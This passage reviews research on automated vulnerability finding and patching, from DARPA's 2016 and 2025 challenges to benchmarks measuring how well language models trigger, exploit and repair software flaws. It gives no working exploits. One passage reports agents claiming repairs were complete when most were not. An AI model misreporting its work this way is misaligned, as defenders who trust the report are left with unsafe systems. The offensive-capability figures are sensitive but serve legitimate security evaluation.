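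Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Xandra came second and Mechanical Phish third. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish both combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, and *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers their methods.

The organizers of Capture the Flag, a contest for the world's best human hacking teams at the DEF CON conference, invited Mayhem to compete over the following days. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said in an announcement by DARPA (2016) that any result "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, even though the organizers had adapted that year's contest to the Grand Challenge's format so that a machine could take part.

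In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker described the Challenge as a proof of principle. That is fair, because the scores don't carry over to ordinary software. The organizers had put a flaw in every program, whereas the owner of a real program doesn't know whether any flaws remain. The qualifying round counted only memory flaws that a team could prove with a crash. Real programs also read files, use networks and depend on other people's code, all of which make symbolic execution much harder. In the final, each machine could install its own patches within minutes, so the contest left out the patch gap.

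The Cyber Grand Challenge programs were harder to analyze than their size suggests, because the organizers designed them to resist automatic analysis. Stephens and colleagues point to the programs' complex protocols and large input spaces. A system that did badly in the contest might therefore do better on some ordinary small programs. For its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA used real open-source projects and let teams use language models.

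### What more machines can buy

The obvious way to find more flaws with a fuzzer is to run it on more machines. Böhme and Falk measured how well that works by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs for more than four processor-years in total. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on another 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, and AFL for at least four days on six more programs. They repeated every experiment 4 to 20 times.

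The researchers simulated thousands of machines instead of running them. They assumed that twice as many machines would generate twice as many inputs per minute, so they divided the time of each discovery by the number of machines.

Adding machines cuts the time needed to find the same flaws roughly in proportion. One machine took almost six hours to find a crash in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute. Finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each additional flaw multiplies the number required by a constant factor. If that factor is two, ten extra flaws take 1,024 times as many machines and twenty take about a million times as many.

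The reason is that some flaws are far rarer than others. If each input has a probability p of triggering a certain flaw, the chance of finding it with n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a fuzzer has a 10% chance of finding it with 100,000 inputs, a 63% chance with a million, and a nearly 100% chance with ten million. A fuzzer therefore finds most flaws that are common relative to its number of inputs and misses most that are much rarer. If about as many flaws fall between one in a million and one in two million as between one in two million and one in four million, and so on, each doubling of the inputs finds about the same number of additional flaws.

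Böhme and Falk expect fuzzing to need more computing power in practice than in their simulations, because real machines lose time sharing their discoveries. In a small test, 32 fuzzers that did not share discoveries did little better than 32 fuzzers working without coverage feedback. The evidence is weaker for vulnerabilities than for coverage, because only a handful of additional vulnerabilities were found in each simulation of the programs with known flaws. The coverage data came from many more programs and mostly showed the same pattern, though the gains were even smaller on some.

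This gives an advantage to whoever fuzzes a program first. In an example from Böhme and Falk, a defender runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and fixes everything it finds, then uses 100 times as many machines for another month and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. However, the attacker would need far less computing to find the flaws the defender has already fixed, and could still exploit them against anyone who hasn't installed the patches.

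Fuzzing therefore differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's main model. Finds don't grow in proportion to effort, and the two sides' finds aren't independent, because everyone finds the same easy flaws. Both differences reduce the number of zero-days an attacker can gain from extra searching.

The exponential growth in computing applies to a fixed fuzzer. A practitioner quoted by Böhme and Falk points out that a better fuzzer can find a particular bug with orders of magnitude less computing, as Driller did in those nine programs. Böhme and Falk derived their result for tools that generate inputs at random, so it may not hold for a language model that reads the code and chooses what to test.

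### What these tools miss

A fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code that it never runs. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that opens video files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had covered the project for seven years, but with only two fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of the code. OpenSSL, the encryption library, has 139 fuzz targets. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes such gaps to a false sense of security among developers who enroll a project and then stop paying attention. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz does not test them.

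Fuzzing more of a project's own code can still miss vulnerabilities in the libraries it depends on. The fuzz targets for Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, reach about 60% of its code. But a document viewer built on Poppler also came with a library for an older file format, which the OSS-Fuzz build left out, and a researcher found a critical vulnerability in that library.

A fuzzer can run code many times and still miss a flaw that only a rare value triggers. GitHub describes a function that ran 1,910 times under a fuzzer without failing, although one particular input would have made it divide by zero. According to The Hacker News, Google said existing fuzz targets written by people could not have found a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades, and warned that running every line of a function does not prove it free of bugs. Fuzzers also tend to miss flaws that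 need gigabytes of data or several seconds to appear, because they limit the size of each input and the time of each run to stay fast.

The largest gap is in logic flaws, where code runs as written but enforces the wrong rule. If a login check lets people in without a password, the program doesn't crash, so neither a fuzzer nor a solver can detect the flaw unless somebody first defines the correct behavior in a form that a machine can check.

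Sometimes a second program can define what counts as wrong behavior. Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to compare 67 Coreutils commands with versions from another package meant to behave identically, and found many differences, including plain errors. Chang and colleagues also reported that fuzzing could catch some logic bugs. But few programs have an equivalent to compare them with, and general rules for wrong behavior tend to come late. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library, involved no memory error. On 16 December 2021, about a week after the flaw became public, Google announced an improvement to help OSS-Fuzz catch it.

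## The AI Cyber Challenge: automated contests with language models

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. As in the 2016 contest, teams built fully automatic cyber reasoning systems. This time the systems searched real open-source software and could use commercial language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits for them. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the August 2024 semifinal to the final, which began in late June 2025.

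### The task and the points

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the code of all seven systems, the organizers' database and interviews with the teams. Several of these researchers had competed in the contest or helped to run it. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They based most of these on old, public flaws but wrote them by hand, so that no model could have memorized them in training.

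In 16 of the challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to find it. In the other 32, the organizers supplied a set of recent changes to the code and gave the systems six hours to find the flaws those changes had introduced. Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets, and a flaw counted only if an input to one of them triggered it.

The systems could earn points in four ways:

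- A proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or otherwise fail, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a code-scanning tool, which might be false, earned up to 1.
- Linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw earned up to 7, but a wrong link cost points instead.

The first three kinds of submission lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organizers then multiplied each challenge's total by

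1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and a team that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. To count as a success, a patch had to stop every proof that any team had submitted for that flaw, and people checked the patches by hand after the contest.

### Results

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the award ceremony, contest manager Andrew Carney gave lower figures of 77% and 61% because he counted 70 planted flaws (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), a total DARPA later corrected. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

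DARPA also reported that the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code. That figure probably counts the same code several times. The 24 projects total about 10 million lines, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, appeared in seven challenges.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Points from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 100.9 |
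| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 101.6 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 68.8 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 54.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 14.2 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 4.9 |

The counts of flaws come from the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and the scores come from Zhang and colleagues. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million.

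The ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many as the winner but came sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Theori, the firm that later found Copy Fail, would have come second without the penalty for wrong submissions, as fewer than a third of its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to crashes and other breakdowns while the systems ran unattended for 143 hours. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably after a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system failed when its central scheduler ran out of memory.

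The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Many of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory, which can take a service down but does not normally give an attacker control of it. The maintainers of one project had found and fixed one of DARPA's 18 in parallel. That is in line with the low rediscovery rates from before language models, but the sample is far too small to show whether models have changed the rate.

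### What came from fuzzing and what from the models

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. In six of them, language models also wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by reading a fuzz target, working out what format it required and writing a short script to produce valid examples. In five systems, a language model agent also read the code, picked a suspicious place and tried to write an input that would trigger a failure there. Failed attempts were still useful because the fuzzer could mutate them. Three teams also gave the model the fuzzer's coverage records to show which code the fuzzer had not yet reached.

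Team Atlanta combined many methods. Several independent bug finders shared their inputs, and the system included symbolic execution and directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer toward a chosen point in the code. Eight different patching agents worked on each flaw until one produced a patch that passed the tests. To find flaws, the 42-b3yond-6ug system relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used models only in supporting roles such as writing inputs. It found 41 flaws, which shows how much fuzzing could find on these challenges.

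To see what the fuzzers could have found alone, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain parallel fuzzer on every planted flaw. It had 16 processor cores and up to six hours per fuzz target, and they repeated the experiment three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a complicated structure and many flaws slow the program down instead of crashing it.

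The contest systems found 54 flaws, and the plain fuzzer missed 22 of them (about 40%), 8 in C and 14 in Java. It would have found the rest within hours if pointed at the right target. Better fuzzers or symbolic execution may explain some of the 22, but Zhang and colleagues credit mainly the models. Three teams added little except models to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that the plain fuzzer missed.

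Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied the recent code changes. A model can read a change and reason about what it might have broken, which a fuzzer cannot do. Directed fuzzing, the older way of using such changes, found no flaws in these challenges that the other systems missed. Models also handled inputs that had to follow a strict format or that the program decompressed or decoded before use.

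Seven flaws were missed by both the plain fuzzer and every contest system. Finding two of them required getting several steps of encryption or similar arithmetic exactly right, and the models made mistakes. The other five were in a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered slowdown kept stopping the fuzzers before they reached deeper code.

Patching depended much more on the models, and the patches were hard to test. Zhang and colleagues gave a working proof for each flaw to two coding agents, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code and a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the simple agent's 57 to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of steps in an endless loop. One patch to an image library stopped the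 crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The better contest systems had a larger share of correct patches, 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, possibly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting.

### The FuzzingBrain V2 rerun

In 2026 researchers at Texas A&M University, who had built the system that came fourth, tested its successor on the contest's 40 C flaws. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, reported these results:

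| System | Flaws found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, in the contest | 29 |
| Claude Code, with human guidance | 26 |
| First FuzzingBrain, in the contest | 14 |

The new system uses models to mark suspicious places in the code, and a second agent discards only those it is certain are harmless. Another agent writes inputs for the remaining places while a fuzzer mutates the inputs that fail. A separate fuzzer searches the whole program in the background.

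The comparison with the contest teams is unfair. For each flaw, Sheng and colleagues gave their system the right fuzz target and sanitizer, while the contest teams had to try every combination, and Wireshark alone had 47 fuzz targets. The rerun also took one challenge at a time, so it avoided the breakdowns that lost the contest teams so many points. It used Claude models from late 2025, newer than those the teams had. The researchers also designed the system after competing on these challenges, so they may have unintentionally adapted it to them. The contest teams' one advantage was more time, with 6 or 12 hours per challenge compared with 2 or 4 in the rerun.

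Claude Code's result is easier to compare with FuzzingBrain V2's, because Claude Code also received the right target and sanitizer and used a Claude model of the same generation. It also had up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. The comparison with the plain fuzzer is more informative, though. Given the right target, the fuzzer found 30 of the same 40 flaws, more than either Claude Code or the contest's winner. FuzzingBrain V2 found six more than the fuzzer, and the models may not account for all of that gain.

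The system found the two encryption flaws that no contest system and no run of the plain fuzzer had found, which is hard to explain by favorable conditions alone. The other evidence comes from versions of the system with one part removed, which Sheng and colleagues tested under the same limits. Without the fuzzer that worked on the suspicious places, the system found 19 flaws, and without the background fuzzer it found 35. Without the tools that showed the agent what the program did with each input, it found 28. Most of that loss was among the 12 flaws they had classed as hard, of which it found one instead of nine.

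A fair test would run every system with the same models on new, unpublished flaws. Searching real software for unknown flaws comes closer to this, since researchers cannot adapt a system to them in advance. Sheng and colleagues reported 41 such flaws in 19 projects. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 26 of the flaws and fixed 23.

### Progress since 2016

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
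|---|---|---|
| Targets | Small programs written for the contest, in compiled form | Real open-source projects, with source code |
| Opponents | Six rival systems that attacked each other | None |
| Points | For keeping programs running, escaping attack and exploiting rivals | Mostly for patches, and for proofs linked to them |
| Time | 96 rounds of about six minutes | 6 or 12 hours per challenge, about 143 hours in all |
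| Test of a patch | Rivals' attacks and the program's speed | All teams' proofs, functional tests and human review |

The 2025 systems worked on much larger programs than the 2016 systems and wrote source-code patches that a maintainer could read and accept. In 2016, nobody had shown a fully automatic system doing this on such a scale. But the 2025 systems also had the source code, ready-made fuzz targets, far more time and, in most challenges, a list of the changes to inspect.

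Comparing success rates doesn't give a rate of improvement either. A plain fuzzer crashed 68 of 126 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round, and a plain fuzzer found 34 of 63 planted flaws in the 2025 challenges. Both rates are 54%, although the programs and computing time were quite different. Adding symbolic execution raised the earlier rate to 61%, and the 2025 systems reached 86%, but that compares one tool with seven systems combined.

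Conditions changed even within the AI Cyber Challenge. In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). DARPA (2024) reported at the time that the systems had found flaws in every project and patched some in four of the five. The share of flaws found rose to 86% ten months later. That rise reflects better models and systems, but also different projects and flaws, larger budgets, three practice rounds, and a rule change that let teams score for patching flaws they had not proved themselves.

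### What planted flaws and patch points leave out

We can count how many planted flaws the systems missed because we know how many were planted. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in real software, so we can't calculate what percentage of them the 25 real flaws represent.

The 86% doesn't carry over to real software, because the organizers chose which flaws to plant. They designed many of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and one other project to test patching, and meant them to be easy to find. A fuzzer found more than half of all the planted flaws within hours. In a project that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, most flaws like these would already be gone, and those that remain are more likely to be ones that fuzzers miss. The planted flaws better represent those in new code that no fuzzer has tested yet.

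The contest also left out flaws that no fuzz target could reach or no automatic check could detect. Its Java challenges went beyond memory errors and included, for example, flaws that let an attacker run their own commands. But finding a logic flaw would have earned no points unless the flaw caused a detectable failure.

Unlike in 2016, no one in the contest tried to exploit a flaw before a patch arrived, which is its biggest omission as a test of the balance between attack and defense. A proof only had to make the program fail, which is usually far short of a working attack. In the formula from the first section, the contest measures how often defenders can find a flaw and write a fix. It doesn't measure the chance that attackers would have found the same flaw, or the share of systems that install the fix in time, which matters even if the patch takes only 45 minutes to write.

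The scoring also favored skills that mainly help defenders, since a patch earned three times as many points as a proof of a vulnerability. An attacker needs only the proof, and all seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, so anyone can run just the part that finds flaws. The systems' success with recent code changes could also help attackers, because a published patch is a change that an attacker can study with a model.

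## Laboratory tests of finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

In laboratory tests, researchers can run many models on the same flaws and score how well each one exploits and repairs them, whereas in the AI Cyber Challenge each system ran once and none had to build a working attack.

### From labeling code to crashing programs

Early tests gave a model a short piece of code, usually a single function, and asked whether it was vulnerable. For the answer key, researchers labeled as vulnerable every function that a past security fix had changed. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) points out that a fix often changes harmless code too, which made many of the labels wrong. Many tests also reported accuracy, which means little when flaws are rare. If one function in 100 is vulnerable, a program that calls every function safe is 99% accurate.

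*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a code model whose F1 score fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicates and wrong labels from the data. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of flaws that get a warning. On the cleaned data, the leading models of the time did little better than chance. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, renaming parts of the code, which doesn't change what a program does, flipped GPT-4's answer in about one case in six.

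Later tests require models to demonstrate a flaw, not just judge whether code is flawed. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) describes four generations of tests. In the first, models labeled code snippets, and in the second they also had to explain the flaw. In the third, they had to write an input that triggers one chosen flaw in a running program. In the current generation, they have to trigger as many different faults as they can.

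*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can trigger a given flaw. It uses 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects and that developers had since fixed. The agent gets the old source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. In June 2025 the best combination of agent and model, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11.9% of tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reported 85.3% for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

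Better models explain only part of that rise. The original tests mostly switched off extended reasoning and stopped each attempt after 100 steps, while GLM-5.3 ran at its highest reasoning setting for up to four hours per task. Wang and colleagues later found that GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of a 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

The 85.3% is also somewhat too high. Ding and Wu found that in 22.4% of the tasks the description, the fix and the recorded crash did not match properly. An input can also pass by triggering a different flaw that disappears between the two versions. When they counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. They relied partly on a language model to identify which flaw each input triggered, and nobody has checked those judgments independently.

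CyberGym gives the agent a description of each flaw, so its main score doesn't measure discovery. An agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. OSS-Fuzz had already found every flaw in the collection, so the test can't show whether models find flaws that fuzzers miss.

Wang and colleagues provide some of the data on overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe had called for. They ran four agents with the same model, GPT-4.1. Together the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best agent alone, so agents with the same model often succeeded on different flaws. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects for unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. A defender who had searched with GPT-5 would therefore have found 57% of the flaws that an attacker found with GPT-4.1,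 while a defender with GPT-4.1 would have found 18% of those an attacker found with GPT-5. The counts are very small, but the overlap is well short of complete.

FuzzingBrain-Bench gives credit for any fault, including unexpected ones. It has 77 challenges from 43 projects in C, C++ and Java. A model can read the source code and submit inputs, but it can't run a fuzzer on the graded program, so its score depends on how well it understands the code. An input counts only if it causes the same crash three times in a row. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 of the 77. In 13 challenges, none of the three Claude models that Sheng and colleagues tested caused a crash.

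Opus 4.8 scored 196 of 579 possible points, which understates how well it did. A challenge was worth more points if fewer of the three models could crash it, so the 13 that none of them crashed account for 195 of the possible points. Opus 4.8 scored about half of the rest. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is circular, because the same three models set the difficulty and were then scored on it. They also counted crashes that looked different as separate finds, so one bug could count more than once.

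### Models against older tools

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, compared language models with older tools on the same code. They trained a small model to judge whether a function is vulnerable and put it in an agent that could look up related functions. They tested it on five projects in which DARPA had planted a total of 25 flaws for the AI Cyber Challenge: the web server Nginx (14 flaws), the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the image library libexif, and the Java projects Tika and ZooKeeper.

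The older tools included the fuzzers AFL++ and Jazzer, and CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns that often indicate a flaw. Each fuzzer had 24 hours on one processor core per fuzz target, while the VulnLLM-R agent finished each project within an hour on one graphics processor. The agents built on language models found the most flaws. The fuzzers found relatively few, and CodeQL found two, both in Tika.

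However, the fuzzers had to meet a higher standard. A fuzzer had to crash the program, while an agent got credit for a flaw if it flagged any function that the official fix changed, so an agent that flags many functions will find flaws by luck. In FreeRDP, the agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, although the project had only two planted flaws. OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 300 hours to check all of Claude's warnings. VulnLLM-R had the lowest rate of false alarms among the agents, but crashes from a fuzzer need no such check.

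The fuzzers also had a small budget. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the plain fuzzer that found most of the contest's C flaws had up to four times as much computing time per fuzz target. The comparison therefore shows that a model can suggest where to look within an hour, but not that it can replace a fuzzer with a normal budget.

### From a crash to a working exploit

A defender who has an input that crashes a program can usually start on a fix, but an attacker generally needs to turn the crash into control of the program. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, in which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues measured how far its models get toward that control. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from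 each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next.

| Severity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5, full control | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-tier crashes as the older models. It also reached full control ten times, which the older models never did, so its largest relative gain was in the skill that attackers need most. Full control was still rare, at about one entry point in 700.

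The jump was even larger in the Firefox test. Anthropic had each model write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and came close on another 29. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

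Those exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser. According to Carlini and colleagues, the test program imitated one part of Firefox and left out defenses such as the sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can do.

Two tests from academic groups support the same conclusion. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of both, and Anthropic ran its own models in each. One of the tests, ExploitGym, covers 898 fixed flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get its own code running on the target. Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals were 226 and 36 when success by any route counted. The broader count is closer to what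 matters to an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw works.

ExploitBench uses 41 fixed flaws in the V8 engine and leaves one of the engine's main defenses switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process with 21 of the flaws over several attempts. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did with 2 flaws when it used its developer's own software. Each model was given the official fix, so the test is closer to the work of an attacker who studies a patch than to that of one who searches for a zero-day. The test does not include a complete attack on a browser, which has further defenses outside V8.

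### Finding and repairing the same flaws

All these tests measure only finding or exploiting flaws, which could make models seem mainly useful to attackers. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) also tests repair, on 920 flaws from 139 projects. In one version, the agent gets an input that crashes the program and has to write a fix. In the other, it gets only the code and must find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. A repair counts if it stops the crash and the project's own tests still pass. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and $10.

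| Model | Repaired a given crash | Triggered a flaw unaided | Triggered and repaired a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first 615 flaws) | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

These models repair a given crash about equally well, but their ability to find one varies almost threefold. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the flaws it triggered. Finding flaws was the bottleneck for defenders, and a model that is better at finding them removes the same bottleneck for attackers.

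The repair figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues found that some patches counted as repairs because they passed the tests, but only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the mistake in place. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem in patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. In the discovery tests, GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of cases, but the repair also stopped the original recorded crash in only 22.2%. The other flaws were real too, so the difference matters little to a defender, but the 65.9% figure doesn't measure a model's chance of finding one particular flaw.

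Success also depends on the budget. Opus 4.5 found and repaired a flaw in 2% of cases with a $2 limit, 11% with $5, 19% with $10 and 34% with no cost limit. A low score on a small budget therefore doesn't mean that a well-funded attacker or defender would also do poorly.

*BountyBench* (2025) covers types of flaws that cause no crash. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bug bounties. The flaws span nine of the ten categories in a standard list of web security risks. It scores detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw as separate tasks. Agents were good at exploiting and patching flaws but had difficulty detecting unknown ones. Because it has only 40 flaws, its results are less precise than CyberGym-E2E's, but they also suggest that detection is the bottleneck.

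This makes disclosure riskier, because a published description or fix gives attackers the part that their models do worst.

### Attack and repair compared directly

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had agents attack and repair the same flaws and compared the results. They graded both tasks with fixed-rule programs, not language models.

Their first set of tests used five software environments whose flaws were not public. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet patched, and one environment was a variant of a protocol that they had built themselves. Seven combinations of model and agent software tried each environment, with and without hints about where the flaw was. Both tasks were scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the program working.

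| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | Repair |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | Repair |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | Attack |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | Attack |

Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair.

The models differed more in attack than in repair. Attack scores ranged from 0.044 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.600 for Claude Opus 5, and both models scored 0.217 on repair. Gemini and the two OpenAI systems scored higher on repair than on attack, but only because their attack scores were low, at 0.133 or less. A model may score low on attack because it refuses to attack or because it lacks the skill, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model helps defenders more than attackers.

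The second set of tests used 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws. The attacking and repairing agents received the same information about the crash. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the fault, and a repair succeeded if the patched program built and the fault no longer appeared.

| System | Successful attacks, out of 209 | Successful repairs, out of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
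| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5's success rate was 11 percentage points higher for attacks than for repairs, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18 points after allowing for flaws that came from the same project. Opus 4.7's was 22.5 points higher for attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex's was 6.7 points higher for repairs, but the 95% interval for that gap includes zero. GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 40 fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but repaired only three fewer, so these two OpenAI models differ almost entirely in attack performance.

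Average scores also obscure weaknesses on particular types of flaw. Opus 4.7 reproduced all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11.

### Repairs that fail against the next attack

A patch that blocks one exploit may leave the flaw open to another. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which a defending agent's software stayed unchanged after the original exploit stopped working. In 92 of them, or 18%, at least one other exploit succeeded. Some of these periods came while the agent was still repairing the flaw, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

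Heldt and colleagues also ran repeated contests in which the attacker could read the defender's latest patch before attacking again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but the attacker also won if the patch broke the program. The rounds were not independent, because the same agents kept playing from where they had left off. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so they don't claim that the attackers got around 115 working patches. They did confirm at least one case in which a patch stopped the first exploit and the attacker then read the patch and found a way past it.

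The agents also overstated their repairs. In the nonpublic environments, 9 of 12 repairs that an agent reported as complete earned less than full marks. A defender who installs such patches without a separate check could wrongly believe that a system is safe.

### Why attack and repair scores don't share a scale

A model that scores 0.333 on attack and 0.500 on repair isn't necessarily better at repair, because each task has its own pass mark and a different choice of pass mark could reverse the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes a working exploit for 50% of flaws and stops the known exploit in 70%, but only 40% of its patches also keep every function intact and block other exploits. The model scores higher on repair if a patch only has to stop the known exploit, but higher on attack if the patch must meet the stricter test.

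Partial credit in the nonpublic tests adds to this problem, because half marks for an exploit and half marks for a patch don't represent the same amount of useful work. Heldt and colleagues say the difference between the scores doesn't measure relative capability. In the test on 209 known flaws, each result is a pass or a fail, which makes the figures easier to interpret, but an exploit and a patch must still meet different standards to pass. Reproducing a crash also falls well short of a successful attack on a real system.

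Heldt and colleagues chose software that they knew well enough to judge the repairs, so their five environments don't represent software in general. A single environment can also change which score is higher. In a further test, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.200 for repair and 0.133 for attack across 15 matched pairs, but without environment A, its average for attack was 0.167 higher than for repair.

Models could score equally on attack and defense tests and still help one side more, because the outcome also depends on who acts first and on how many systems install a patch in time.

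### Answers in the training data

Most of these tests use old flaws whose descriptions, fixes and sometimes exploits are public. A model that saw them in training may recall an answer instead of working it out. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known Linux flaws, it referred to published exploitation guides in a few cases. Nie and colleagues suspected that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were recalling answers when they correctly flagged Nginx flaws that depended on code they had not been shown.

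Researchers usually check whether a model benefits from having seen flaws in training by comparing its results on flaws from before and after its training data ends. In CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of older flaws and 5.6% of newer ones, but the difference could be chance because it succeeded on only 8 of the 142 newer flaws. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on older flaws and 13.0% on newer ones, which was also not a statistically significant difference. For the models with enough data, these results rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

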